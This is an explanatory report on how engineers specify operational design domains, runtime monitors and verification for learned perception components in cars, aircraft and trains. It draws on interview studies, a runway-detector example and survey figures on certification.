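# Engineering dependable AI components: what industry reports about operational design domains, verification and the step from prototype to service

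## Dependability, AI components and the operational design domain

Aircraft, trains, cars and industrial machines increasingly contain AI components, which are software whose behaviour is learned from data rather than written by a programmer. For example, a neural network can learn from thousands of images to locate a runway in a camera image, or a pedestrian in front of a car. An AI component is one part of a larger system that also includes conventional equipment, such as sensors, displays, brakes and ordinary code, and it is useful only if the whole system works.

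These systems are often safety-critical, meaning that a failure can injure or kill people or destroy property, so buyers and authorities want them to be dependable. Dependability is the justified ability of a system to deliver its service without unacceptably frequent or severe failures. "Justified" means that there are reasons to expect the system to keep working and that an outsider can check them. A clean record is not enough, because a braking system that has never failed may just have been lucky so far. Safety engineers have long experience of producing such reasons for conventional equipment, but machine learning disrupts one step of their method.

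### How conventional safety engineering works

Safety engineering follows much the same steps across industries. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists them: engineers identify hazards, estimate how likely and how serious each one is, choose safeguards, write these down as safety requirements, build the system, show that it meets the requirements, and keep monitoring it in service.

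Suppose the hazard is that a pilot forgets to lower the landing gear of a light aircraft and lands with the wheels up. The requirement might be to sound a horn within one second when the aircraft is below 150 metres with the gear up and the throttle near idle. Programmers write code to meet this requirement and record which requirement each piece of code serves. If a piece of code serves none, somebody has to explain why it is there. Testers derive their tests from the same requirement, checking the warning at 149 and 151 metres, with the gear half down, and with a failed height sensor. If a test fails, everyone can see which part of the requirement the code violates.

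Engineers usually draw this process as a V. The left arm runs down from the needs of the whole system to the requirements of each component and then to the code, and the right arm runs back up through tests at each level. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification meets the real need. Testing the horn at 149 metres is verification, while using a simulator to find out whether 150 metres leaves a pilot enough time to react is validation.

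The results go into an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In some industries, an authority or accredited body then certifies the product, which means it examines the evidence and formally finds that the product meets stated requirements. Civil aviation has a well-established chain of standards for certification. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes them: ARP4754 for developing the system, ARP4761 for assessing its safety, DO-178 for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware.

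### The missing specification

All of this depends on the sentence about 150 metres, and for many tasks that engineers now give to neural networks, nobody can write an equivalent. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, asks "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" The left arm of the V assumes that engineers can fully describe what each component should do. A rule about upright figures with two legs misses a child in a pushchair and a man bent over a bicycle, and each correction to the rule leads to another exception. People seem to understand such categories partly through examples, and the network works in roughly the same way.

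*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that engineers turned to training components from examples because perception is difficult to specify. A team that can write the complete specification can usually program the function and has less reason to train anything. The gap in the specification therefore tends to appear where machine learning is most attractive, and it would be a mistake to attribute it to sloppy paperwork.

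In practice, the training data take the place of the specification, and they are always incomplete. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has analysed a landing aid whose network takes colour images of 512 by 512 pixels. The number of possible images in this format has about 1.9 million digits. Most are noise that no camera would record, but nobody can list the rest. The National Academies explain that safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which means that an image between two training images should get an answer between theirs. Some learning methods satisfy this assumption poorly.

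Training a model does not verify it. A trained model is correct on its training set, within the limits of the model and the learning algorithm, but this does not guarantee that it will be correct on new images. The National Academies describe a classifier for bears and dogs that used snow in the background as evidence for bears. Such a classifier can pass every test on photographs from the same collection. Labeling errors also cause problems, because a misplaced box around an object is, in effect, an error in the specification.

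Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, list further assumptions that stop holding. Conventional safety engineering relies on a human who can take over, on deterministic behaviour that makes testing meaningful, and on a well-defined operating context. Their running example is an automatic emergency brake, for which no human reacts fast enough to serve as a fallback. They write its safety condition in one line:

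EB(S) ⊆ S

S is the safety envelope, the set of situations known to be safe (including some that the driver can no longer control), and EB is the braking manoeuvre. The line means that if the car starts anywhere in S and brakes, it ends up in S. Apart from the question of how the car knows where it is, proving this looks like ordinary engineering. S describes the true positions and speeds of objects, but the learned component only estimates them and sometimes misses an object.

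Rueß and Burton also distinguish two easily confused causes of difficulty. Some of it comes from the task, since an open road contains situations that nobody foresaw, and a hand-written program would have to handle them too. The rest comes from the technique, for instance the sensitivity of neural networks to small changes in their input. Better networks would reduce the difficulties caused by the technique, but much of the difficulty of the task would remain.

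Part of the old method still applies. Requirements for the whole system can be precise, such as a maximum error in the displayed runway position. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* argues that engineers can also write careful requirements for the data, and can use coverage as a substitute for completeness, as software testers already do. Partial rules help too, such as rejecting any detected pedestrian taller than nine feet. Such a check removes false alarms but cannot find a pedestrian the network missed. Formal proof covers only narrow classes of disturbance and does not scale to large networks, so the National Academies conclude that verification has to rely on testing.

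### The operational design domain

If engineers cannot state the right answer for every input, they can still state the conditions in which they expect a system or AI component to work as intended. These conditions are called its operational design domain, or ODD. The concept comes from automated driving, where the standards body SAE International included it in J3016, its document on levels of driving automation. The ODD of a driving function might be motorways in daytime and good weather. Outside those conditions, its makers do not promise that it will work, and it should either not operate or hand over control.

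An ODD makes a system safer by restricting the conditions in which it operates. *Autonomous Systems on a Leash*, an article from Fraunhofer's institute for cognitive systems in Germany, compares how open an environment is with how much automation it permits. Driverless underground trains already run on closed tracks, and robots work unattended inside safety cages. On public roads, according to the article, a human generally still has to supervise. Road traffic has moved further than that in some cities, but the trade-off remains. Designers do not have to handle the conditions they exclude, but customers get no service in those conditions. Railways and shipping have since adapted the ODD concept.

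Aviation also uses the ODD, but applies it to the AI component rather than the whole system. In the second issue of its guidance on machine learning, published in March 2024, EASA gives the whole system an "operational domain", which is the set of conditions it is designed for (EASA, 2024). The ODD applies to the AI component and the software that prepares its input and processes its output. EASA adds the ODD because the operating conditions that aircraft designers already record are not detailed enough to decide which images to collect. For a camera-based component, the ODD adds quantities such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. EASA defines the ODD by the range and distribution of each parameter, so it also covers how often values occur.

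The resulting vocabulary is confusing. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2025), in *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation*, note that EASA uses "operational domain" for what the car industry calls an ODD. In the car industry, "operational domain" means all conditions that can occur. A reader who moves between the two industries has to check each time whether a document describes the vehicle or the component inside it.

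The ranges at the two levels need not match. A component may have a narrower range than its system, for example if the aircraft can fly in weather in which the network performs poorly, and something else then has to cover the difference. Occasionally the component's range is wider, because training on values just outside the system's range tends to improve performance at its border.

Engineers also define the operational design domain (ODD) differently for cars and aircraft. Road-vehicle teams tend to work from scenarios, such as a car cutting in on a wet motorway. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) starts from the data instead and defines the dimensions along which each parameter can vary. Neither approach settles how to define an ODD for a new product. Werner and colleagues observe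 that EASA sets the objective and leaves the method to the developer, and Stefani (2026) adds that in practice an ODD is often just a list, which falls far short of demonstrating that the domain has been covered.

### A runway detector

EASA's landing aid, developed by Daedalean, is a good running example. It is designed for small aircraft landing on hard-surface runways in daytime and good visibility. A neural network finds the runway in images from a forward-facing camera on the nose, and conventional software tracks it from frame to frame and calculates how far the aircraft is from the ideal glide path. The pilot sees the result on a display and stays in control, but EASA judges that the system can still contribute to failures as severe as "hazardous", one step below catastrophic. The detector can fail by reporting no runway or by reporting one in the wrong place. The second failure is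 probably worse because the display then looks normal.

A small ODD for such a detector could look like this.

| Parameter | Range | Can the aircraft measure it in flight? |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) | Yes, from satellite positioning and a stored runway location |
| Vertical approach angle | 2.2° to 3.8° | Yes, from the same sources |
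| Lateral approach angle | Up to 4° either side of the centreline | Yes, from the same sources |
| Time of day | Daylight | Yes, from clock, date and position |
| Visibility | At least 6 km, no fog or rain | Partly: the airport may report a value, but not for the camera's line of sight |
| Runway markings | Threshold stripes and centreline present, nothing in front of them | Not independently: a database can list the markings, but only an image shows their present state |

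The distances and angles come from Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), who tested their own runway detector in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. Their ODD also limits roll, pitch and yaw, and requires clear daylight, distinctive markings and an unobstructed view. The 6 km visibility limit is only an illustration, chosen because the camera has to see a runway 5.6 km away. If distance and angle are measured from the same point on the runway, an aircraft 5.6 km away must be roughly 210 to 370 metres above that point. The permitted height band narrows as the aircraft gets closer. The visibility limit could also fall, since the camera needs much less clear air at one nautical mile from the runway. EASA's definition allows parameters to depend on each other in this way, but a plain list of ranges does not show it.

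The right-hand column matters because conditions change during a flight. An ODD exit is the moment when actual conditions leave the ODD, and a person or a system has to notice it. This is one task for a runtime monitor, a function that checks a component in operation and triggers a fallback when its output should not be trusted. In the landing aid, the fallback might be to blank the display, so that the pilot lands by eye or goes around. For the first four rows, the monitor needs a few comparisons against fixed limits, which engineers can verify by conventional methods.

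Visibility and markings are harder to check. A second vision component could look for fog or missing paint, but the National Academies warn that such a detector makes errors of its own, which can threaten safety. If both components use the same camera, one dirty lens may cause both to fail. Dario and colleagues checked only the aircraft's position and attitude in their experiment because the images in their dataset had no weather or lighting information attached. An aircraft might still be able to obtain that information.

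### Conditions met, designed for and trained on

The table helps distinguish the conditions the detector will meet, the conditions in its ODD, and the conditions in its training data, which people often confuse. The detector may well meet fog on the approach, which the ODD excludes. A distant runway under a low evening sun may be inside the ODD but rare in the training images. An input unlike a component's training data is called an out-of-distribution input, and it can occur even when every parameter in the table is within range.

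Training data may fall outside the ODD. Dario and colleagues checked a public set of 12,212 synthetic runway images and found that only 7,868, about 64 per cent, met the ODD's limits on position and attitude. They removed the others, which showed situations for which the detector was not intended, and divided the rest by runway into 6,410 training images from 22 runways and 1,458 validation images from another five. The training set was still narrow, since 22 runways had to represent every marked runway on which an aircraft might land. The 64 per cent applies to one dataset and one definition of the ODD, but it shows how much a dataset and an ODD can differ when different people produce them for different purposes.

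A network can fail on an image that closely resembles its training data and succeed on an unfamiliar one. The inputs it gets right form a separate set, which nobody can map in advance because that would require the true answer for every image.

The ODD itself may also leave something out. EASA uses the word "novelty" for data that fall inside every stated range but would fall outside if the ODD had one more parameter. For example, standing water may mirror the sun on a clear day after rain. Time, distance, angle, visibility and markings are all within range, but the network may still be unable to handle the image. A monitor that checks only the listed parameters will not raise an alarm.

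### What engineers report

Engineers who put AI components into products describe three recurring difficulties. They lack agreed methods for stating the conditions under which a component can be trusted and for monitoring those conditions in operation. Few of their systems go through certification. Their prototypes rarely become dependable products, because a proof of concept shows that a function is feasible but not that it is safe or maintainable in service.

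Several kinds of evidence bear on these reports. Interviews and workshops, usually with small groups, record where engineers get stuck and how they explain it. Surveys give figures on certification, verification and monitoring, but only for those who chose to answer. Case studies try out methods for writing an operational design domain (ODD) and for showing ODD coverage, meaning how far data and tests span the domain and follow its expected distribution. Statistical theory gives the failure rate that a certain amount of testing can support, and formal proof can sometimes give stronger assurance for a narrower claim. Experiments measure how many errors a monitor catches and how many good outputs it rejects. Standards and regulators' documents set out what an applicant has to show, including what EASA calls learning assurance, the planned and documented evidence that a learned component was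 properly specified, trained and verified. Case reports follow single products from prototype towards service, though companies have little reason to publish reports on products that never reached service.

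## What engineers say in interviews and workshops

Some of the most detailed accounts of why an operational design domain (ODD) is hard to write come from engineers who build perception systems for cars, the sensors and software that find the road, other vehicles and people. Researchers usually collect these accounts in semi-structured interviews, where they ask every participant the same open questions and follow up on interesting answers. They then "code" the transcripts, labelling each statement by topic and grouping the labels into themes. The result is a list of difficulties, partly in the engineers' own words, with the researchers' view of how the difficulties are connected.

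### Agreeing on what an ODD contains

Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022), in *Setting AI in context*, interviewed 13 people who worked on automated driving. Seven worked for suppliers of sensor systems in Sweden and the United States, and four for car makers in Sweden, China and Japan. The other two came from a Japanese automotive research company and the Swedish Transport Administration. To get a mix of roles, the researchers spoke to functional safety managers and product owners as well as function developers, who build features such as adaptive cruise control to specifications written by others. After two rounds of coding, a separate group of three researchers checked the themes. Four of the interviewees then voted on them, and the published list contains only the difficulties that a majority of those four recognised.

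All 13 participants accepted the SAE J3016 definition of an ODD when the interviewers showed it to them, but most then called it incomplete. They said it left out the driver's behaviour and the state of the vehicle, such as what its sensors can currently do. A system that hands control back to a person may be unsafe if that person is drunk. Ten of the 13 wanted the ODD to mention road and lane conditions explicitly. Most also wanted a description of the conditions just outside the ODD, where the system performs worse but is still safe. A car that drives into thickening fog would then have some time to slow down or hand over control.

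The interviewees also disagreed about whether to start from the use case or the ODD. One said their team begins with a use case, such as lane keeping. The team identifies the situations in which people would use the function, analyses the vehicle and its surroundings in those situations, and writes the ODD from the result. Another interviewee's team writes a first ODD, keeps only the use cases that fit it, learns what the system can do, and then widens the ODD step by step. The first approach gives an ODD that matches what customers want but may exceed what the network can handle. With the second, the system is more likely to work within its limits, though customers may find those limits too narrow to be useful.

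Vocabulary causes trouble under either approach. An ODD may require "good weather conditions", but the interviewees had no agreed way of defining them. Descriptions of the weather are harder to compare than speed limits, and may differ without anybody noticing. All 13 interviewees complained that there was no standard format, and one description of the whole process was "blurry and unsharp by nature". The lack of a standard is worse for suppliers, because each car maker, and sometimes each team within it, has its own idea of an ODD.

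Some difficulties have more to do with organisation than with language. Engineers have to make assumptions about the operating conditions, for instance that a measured quantity changes linearly, and they often do not record them as assumptions. A developer who reads the requirement a year later cannot tell which parts are guesses. The person who writes a requirement often has no direct contact with the person who implements it. Every function developer in the sample complained that they could not see how others had negotiated the requirements, and a majority of all interviewees agreed. Developers who discover that the conditions differ from the description often have no way to report it back.

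According to Heyn and colleagues, this uncertainty makes ODDs too cautious. Developers who do not know the real operating conditions choose a very narrow ODD and widen it only after proving each small extension safe. The interviewees objected to the reason for this caution, although many safety engineers would call the approach good practice. A team that excludes rain only because nobody could tell it how much to expect is worse off than one that has found a hazard in rain. Without that information, a team may spend months testing extensions whose safety was never in doubt and still miss the condition that matters. None of the interviewees had a method for showing that an ODD was complete.

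### ODD exits and edge cases

Between December 2021 and April 2022, researchers held seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies that work on machine-learned perception for driving. They found the participants through open calls to the Swedish car industry and through their own contacts. Each interview lasted one and a half to two hours. At least three researchers coded each transcript, and others reviewed the codes. Roughly 20 people, many of them interviewees, then discussed the results in a workshop.

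ODDs came up in all seven sessions, and 12 of the 19 participants talked about them. Several distinguished between ODD detection, which is recognising that the conditions for a function now hold so that it may switch on, and noticing an ODD exit. For both tasks, engineers have to decide what the car should look for and how accurately it has to recognise it. This depends on the place, because the moving objects on a motorway differ from those in a town. If a car does not notice that it has joined a motorway, the driver has to keep driving, but if it does not notice that it has left, it continues in conditions it was not designed for. The 13 interviewees of 2022 had already reported that there was no good practice for checking whether a system was still within its intended conditions.

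Eleven participants brought up scenarios and edge cases, which are scenarios rare or extreme enough to be missing from the data. Engineers collect situations from real traffic, work out what the car should do in each, and use the collection as a kind of specification in place of complete requirements. They then have to judge when the collection is large enough. One participant asked how to define the box that a detector should draw around a child, and how to make sure the data covered a wide enough variety of children.

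Edge cases are also hard for the people who label the images. A labeller may have to mark which vehicles are in the same lane as the camera car. While the camera car is changing lanes, it could be counted as in both lanes or in neither, and different labellers choose differently. Roads with two sets of lane markings cause the same confusion. One participant's team rechecked labels from rainy nights because it expected more people in the images to be labelled wrongly than in daylight. Labels therefore tend to be least reliable in the conditions where good training examples matter most.

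Collecting more examples is also difficult. Animals on the road are rare, so a team has to search through large amounts of recorded driving for a few useful frames. Other situations are too dangerous to stage, and simulation is the obvious alternative. Several participants used it heavily, but they disagreed about how much it proves. One thought that artificial camera images were not yet realistic enough for validation, and that proving them realistic would take more real data than validating without them. Another suggested comparing the same measurements in simulation and on the road. Simulators have improved since these discussions in early 2022, but a team still has to show that its own is realistic for the situations it cannot stage.

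### Where requirements stop

The most common subject in the group interviews, discussed by 17 of the 19 participants, was how to break down a requirement for the whole car into a requirement for the learned component. For instance, a car must stop before it hits a pedestrian. From the car's speed and brakes, an engineer can calculate how far away the system must detect the pedestrian, and from that distance, roughly how accurate the perception system must be. The traditional method works up to this point, although the participants did not find it easy.

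Engineers next have to translate the accuracy a system needs into requirements for data quality. One participant could estimate the accuracy that a function needed but could not say how precisely labellers should draw bounding boxes, because that depended on how the software used them. The requirement therefore went to the developers, who had to translate it again, and the participant worried that information would be lost in the process. Image quality is similarly hard to specify, because engineers can measure sharpness objectively but a network's performance does not rise in proportion to it.

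Participants also did not know what level of performance to require. One wondered whether it was enough to recognise 99 per cent of the boxes. That figure does not show which objects are missed, or when. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame and finds her in the next, the car can probably still brake, but it may hit her if the misses all fall in the same two seconds. Teams must also balance recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, against precision, the share of its reports that are correct. They can raise recall by accepting weaker evidence, but the car will then brake more often for shadows. Customers sometimes set a clear accuracy requirement for labels that nobody could meet with the images they sent.

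Participants disagreed on what to do about this. Some wanted to connect the top-level requirements to measurable targets for perception. One thought requirements could not capture an autonomous vehicle's behaviour, and described starting with a rough goal, such as driving a certain route, then building something, testing it and learning from the result. Others kept the traditional method for everything except the learned part. The positions are fairly close, since even the participant who rejected the V-model ended up testing against a structured database of scenarios. They disagreed mostly about whether the requirements should exist before the first prototype or come out of testing it.

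Redundancy is a partial solution, in which a team uses several algorithms and sensors to detect the same pedestrian so that no single component has to be nearly perfect. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 100, and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only once in 10,000 cases. But the misses may well be correlated if both detectors are networks trained on the same images, so the participants recommended using different methods and, ideally, different datasets. They also pointed out that extra sensors and computers cost money and drain the battery.

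Seven participants described how hard it is to find out why a car missed one of its targets when its system mixes learned models with ordinary code. Each module may work as intended while the combination behaves strangely. They wanted to trace requirements to datasets and trained models as well as to code. One participant noted that a small error in a learned component can make the whole system fail, rather than just perform slightly worse.

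### From a vague ODD to a vague monitor

Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) extended the question from training data to runtime monitors in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*. They interviewed ten people for 60 to 90 minutes each. The five participating companies worked on telecommunication networks, cars, automated driving, industrial cameras and efficient deep learning for connected devices. The interviewees included developers, a data scientist, a requirements engineer, a functional safety manager and two academics with industrial experience. Two researchers coded the transcripts, a focus group of 13 discussed the themes, and two other researchers then assigned the statements to those themes. The team sorted 117 statements about training data and 77 about monitors into 17 challenges.

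These challenges are connected. Suppose a car maker specifies a function for use in good weather. The team that collects training images has to decide whether drizzle counts as good weather, and how many images should show wet asphalt or a low sun. The ODD specifies neither, so the team uses roughly the same mix as in its last project. The network then performs well in some range of weather that nobody has written down. Finally, an engineer has to design a monitor that switches the function off when the weather is no longer good, and has to guess the limit because there is no data requirement. If there were a requirement such as a minimum brightness for the images, the monitor could calculate the average brightness of each image and raise an alarm when it fell below that minimum.

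Three interviewees said that an unclear design domain made it difficult to specify training data. Six had no requirements for the variety of the data or no criteria for its completeness. One recalled being told to collect data in varying weather and asked, "What does that mean?" Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Four said they had no guidelines for selecting data, and some selection followed undocumented habits. Five had difficulty defining the measurements and limits for a monitor. Many networks produce a confidence score with each answer, but the interviewees did not know how that score related to the chance that the answer was correct.

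Later steps also affect earlier ones. Engineers can use a monitor to find unusual situations on the road and add them to the training data, but they lack the measure of variety this requires. Another listed challenge is an ODD that depends on the available data. For example, a company with many recordings from Swedish motorways may end up with an ODD that reflects conditions on those roads. That can be sensible if someone checks whether the company's customers drive in such conditions.

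No one has measured how often a vague ODD leads to a poor monitor. Heyn and colleagues inferred some of the links from the wording of the statements, and another team might have inferred different ones. The connection is also weaker for some conditions. A monitor for the runway detector, for example, can check distance and approach angle without any knowledge of the training images. The problem is most serious for conditions that engineers describe in words, such as weather, dirt or worn markings, which are the conditions the 13 interviewees of 2022 lacked a vocabulary for.

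Engineers who know what to monitor still have to fit the monitor into the product. A car's computers have little spare memory and processing power, so one interviewee, a function developer and test engineer, wanted monitors to use very little of either or to run on a separate device. A slow monitor can also delay the system's response. The same interviewee observed that a second check reduces the number of correct detections that get through. If a detector finds 98 of 100 pedestrians and the monitor rejects three of those detections, the car acts on only 95. The published quotations about these problems all come from this one person, so they are better evidence that the problems exist than that they are common.

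Because engineers cannot show that the network is safe, they often build the safety argument on the monitor alone. One function developer objected that safety has "moved from the model to the monitor" and said it should come from both. The functional safety manager said that if only the monitor has a safety rating, engineers must show that a fault in the network cannot corrupt the monitor's memory or messages. This is conventional work, but it adds work to a component that was meant to make things simpler. Heyn and colleagues recommend dividing the safety requirements between the network and the monitor. This could make the monitor smaller, but engineers would again have to work out how to specify the training data.

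Five of the ten said that the safety standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance for machine learning. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 sets target failure rates for hardware, but for software it prescribes a development process. This made sense for conventional code, which does not wear out and gives the same result for the same input. A network that misses one pedestrian in a thousand is statistically more like unreliable hardware. Participants in the group interviews made a similar complaint, though one added that ordinary electronics does not work perfectly either. They already knew of several standards in preparation. Two have since appeared, ISO 34503 on describing ODDs in 2023 and ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles in 2024. The complaints predate both, and engineers would probably phrase them differently now.

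### Whether explanations would help

Four of the ten interviewees described their network as a black box, meaning they could see its inputs and outputs but not what happened in between. They could not predict how it would fail, so they did not know what a monitor should look for. The problem is partly technical, because nobody can read the reason for a decision directly from the millions of numbers in a network. There are also commercial obstacles. "That's not our choice," one interviewee said, explaining that a supplier refused to disclose the details. The researchers recommended less restrictive protection of intellectual property. When they put their five recommendations to six specialists from a related automotive project in November 2023, this was the only one anyone disagreed with.

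Methods for the technical part are called explainable AI, or XAI. One common method colours the parts of an image that most influenced the network's answer. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) reports on interviews with 15 experts from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, held between January and March 2024. The interviews covered the experts' own use of such methods, then certification, then their hopes for the future. The experts found the methods useful for discovering biases and errors during development. They expected less benefit for certification, because a certifier needs complete and correct information about a system and an explanation supplies only part of it.

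The classifier that used snow as evidence for bears shows why these two judgments are compatible. A developer who colours the influential parts of a few photographs will see that the network relies on the snow, and can then collect photographs of bears in summer. A certifier wants to know that no other such shortcut remains, which no number of coloured photographs can show. The colouring method can also be wrong about what the network used. Explanation methods do not remove the supplier's secrecy, but some need only inputs and outputs and so work on a component whose internals are confidential.

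Explanations may come late in a project. Participants in the group interviews on driving said they tried to get the system working first and looked into the network when its performance disappointed them. A team that works in this order may settle its architecture and data before it learns what the network relies on.

Dependability specialists are similarly cautious about the whole field. *Insides to Trustworthy AI-based Embedded Systems* (2024) combines results from TEACHING, a research project on AI in autonomous systems, with discussions from an expert workshop at an international computer safety conference. The experts concluded that assuring the dependability of such systems was still an unsolved problem and that no single solution would fit every case. They were more positive about the growing understanding between specialists from different fields. A workshop conclusion is less informative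 than an interview about a particular product because it includes only what all the participants could accept. Still, it shows that specialists working on the problem outside the Swedish car industry did not think they had solved it by 2024.

### Trains, aircraft and medical devices

More recent interviews come from other industries. In *Insights from Railway Professionals*, Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025) interviewed eight people in the United Kingdom to find out whether ideas about automation transfer from cars to trains. The participants, recruited through the train drivers' union ASLEF, were current and former drivers, union safety staff and people who had designed routes. They knew railways well but did not develop AI components.

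The participants all thought that driving a train was fundamentally different from driving a car. Two of them explained that a car driver mostly reacts to signals as they appear, while a train driver has to know kilometres in advance where the signals and level crossings are and how fast to enter a station. Learning a new route takes weeks or months of riding in the cab, followed by an exam. The participants did not want automation to replace drivers, but they liked the idea of help with reading signs and signals. This suggests that an ODD that lists only weather and track conditions leaves out something important, since a human driver's competence applies to particular routes. A camera system trained on one line may need its own equivalent of route knowledge, or at least tests on each new line.

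The interviewees also had different ideas of safety. Drivers tended to regard the line as safe as long as they did their job properly. Those who designed routes associated safety with following the rules, which change after each accident investigation. The union's safety staff and a driver trainer did not share a single view. One union official pointed out that closing a railway sends passengers to their cars, where they are at greater risk. The same argument applies to the overly cautious ODDs that car engineers described. A train that stops whenever its vision system is uncertain is safe in itself, but it may make travel as a whole more dangerous.

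Hunter and colleagues also raise an objection to ODDs that did not come from their interviewees. They argue that the number of combinations grows too quickly, because engineers have to ask whether a system works in rain, in the dark, and in both together. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations. They prefer to model hazards separately for a given area, and to help fill in the model they asked drivers about the strangest objects the drivers had seen on the track. Drivers may well remember edge cases that a few months of recorded images would miss.

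The railway industry also lacks standards for AI. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a position paper on railway applications, argues that nobody can show that an algorithm complies with the rules until those rules exist. It describes the aerospace and car industries as more advanced, with explicit requirements. The car engineers interviewed a few years earlier described their own industry less favourably. New standards may explain some of the difference, but an industry's problems are also harder to see from outside.

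In aviation, Dario and colleagues wrote in 2026 that defining an ODD for a learned component was still complex. They note that people use the term both for the conditions they ideally expect and for the conditions they can actually specify. These are researchers' observations rather than interview answers, but the researchers had just had to define an ODD for an experiment, and their observations closely resemble what car engineers said in 2022.

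*Responsibility and Regulation* (2024) reports four one-hour interviews in the medical device sector, two with a software specialist at a regulator and two with a three-person development team at an international manufacturer. The team had brought a learned feature for simple image classification to market, which is unusual among the interviewees in these studies. The regulatory environment was nonetheless "very risk aversive", in the paper's words. Four people cannot represent an industry, but the case shows that an AI component can reach the market under a cautious regulator, at least when its task is narrow.

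*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) reviews earlier publications, including eight interview studies from finance, healthcare, retail, telecommunications, the car industry and other fields. The most frequently reported challenges were finding which part of a system had caused a problem, and gaps in skills and organisation. The first supports what car engineers reported in 2022. Most of the systems in the review run on servers, where memory is plentiful and a wrong answer rarely injures anyone, so the review offers little evidence about monitors in cars. Even for server-based systems, a common complaint is that monitoring creates extra work, which survey respondents also reported in *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025).

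### Who the interviewees were

The individual interview studies are small, and the ones that deal with ODDs in most detail come from closely connected places.

| Subject | Date | People | Where they worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions and ODDs (Heyn and colleagues) | Published 2022 | 13 | Car industry in Sweden, the United States, China and Japan; one Swedish authority |
| Perception for driving (group interviews) | December 2021 to April 2022 | 19 | Five companies, recruited mainly through the Swedish car industry |
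| Training data and monitors (Heyn and colleagues) | Published 2023 | 10 | Five companies in cars, telecommunications, cameras and connected devices; two academics |
| Explainability and certification | January to March 2024 | 15 | Experts from Germany, Austria and Switzerland |
| Medical devices | Published 2024 | 4 | One regulator and one manufacturer |
| Railways (Hunter and colleagues) | Published 2025 | 8 | Drivers, route designers and union staff in the United Kingdom |

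The table adds up to 69 people, or fewer if anyone took part twice. The first three rows cover 42 of them and supply nearly everything that engineers themselves said about ODDs. Researchers in Gothenburg led the studies in the first and third rows, and the car industry dominates all three. Counting publications can overstate how many people were interviewed. Researchers used the seven group interviews for at least three articles and the ten individual interviews for two, so five articles may represent only 29 people.

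The numbers within each study also do not show how common a view is across the industry. Five of ten interviewees said that safety standards gave them little guidance, but the researchers had chosen people with different roles to hear as many kinds of problem as possible. An engineer who did not mention the cost of monitors may have had no problem with it, or may have used the hour to talk about something else. In the group interviews, participants may also have been reluctant to contradict a colleague. The researchers found few new topics after the fifth of the seven sessions, which suggests that they had heard most of the topics that engineers at these companies would raise. Engineers who build machine tools or aircraft might have raised others.

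Interviews are better than questionnaires at showing how a difficulty arises. A questionnaire could show that many engineers find ODDs hard to define, but it probably wouldn't show that two colleagues write them in opposite orders, or that a developer cannot tell an assumption from a fact. Interviews also show where roles disagree. Function developers complained about requirements given without reasons, while a functional safety manager worried about keeping the monitor separate from the network. Both were reasonable concerns about different parts of the same problem.

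Some roles are almost absent from the interviews and workshops. The two studies by Heyn and colleagues included nobody whose main job was labelling images, although labelling errors came up repeatedly in the group interviews. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), a study of data quality under European regulation, included data collectors, labellers and compliance officers among its 14 interviewees, but it did not focus specifically on safety-critical products. A labeller who has to decide which lane a car is in while it changes lanes probably knows things about an ODD that the people who wrote it do not.

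## What surveys count: certification, verification and monitoring

Questionnaires reach more people than interviews, and their results can be reported as percentages. Many of the percentages below are based on only 30 or 40 answers, so they may be less reliable than they look beside interview quotations.

### One system in four

*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports an online survey that West Virginia University and NASA ran between April and June 2019. The team invited contacts and mailing lists, advertised at conferences, and wrote to more than 300 researchers who had published papers on autonomy. Of the 129 people who started, 110 qualified because they had worked on autonomous systems or used model-based software engineering, in which engineers draw a model of the software and often generate the code from it. Space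 was the most common industry (40 per cent), followed by aviation (16), the military (13) and cars (9).

Much of the work was safety-critical. Of 97 respondents, 45 per cent said a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, the two most serious levels for aircraft software. Another 39 per cent chose the next level, "major".

Forty-one people answered the questions on certification. Of these, 24 per cent said their system had gone through a certification process, and 26 per cent said that autonomous components were part of a certified system. The researchers define autonomous components as parts that let a system act without direct human control, such as vision-based navigation, whether or not they learned from data. If the two percentages describe the same projects, most of the certified systems included their autonomous components, but this is only a guess because the published totals do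 not show how individual answers combine.

The second percentage also cannot be based on all 41 people, because ten of 41 is 24 per cent and eleven is 27. Two or three people probably skipped the question.

### How much 41 answers can support

Twenty-four per cent of 41 is ten people. For a share p among n randomly chosen people, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

which here is about 6.7 percentage points. A common rule of thumb goes two standard errors either side, giving 11 to 38 per cent. Wilson's method, which works better for small samples, gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 14 to 39 per cent. A true rate of one in seven could plausibly have produced this result, and so could a rate of nearly two in five.

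The interval accounts only for random sampling error, and the respondents were not a random sample. It also leaves out the 69 qualified respondents who did not answer about certification. The rate among all 110 would be 9 per cent if none of the 69 had worked on certified systems and 72 per cent if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but the missing answers could matter more than the sampling error. The certification questions came late in a 48-question survey, and many people may have run out of patience. Others may have been concerned about confidentiality, which Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues suggest may explain why only 9 per cent of respondents came from the car industry, compared with 33 per cent in the team's earlier survey on model-based engineering.

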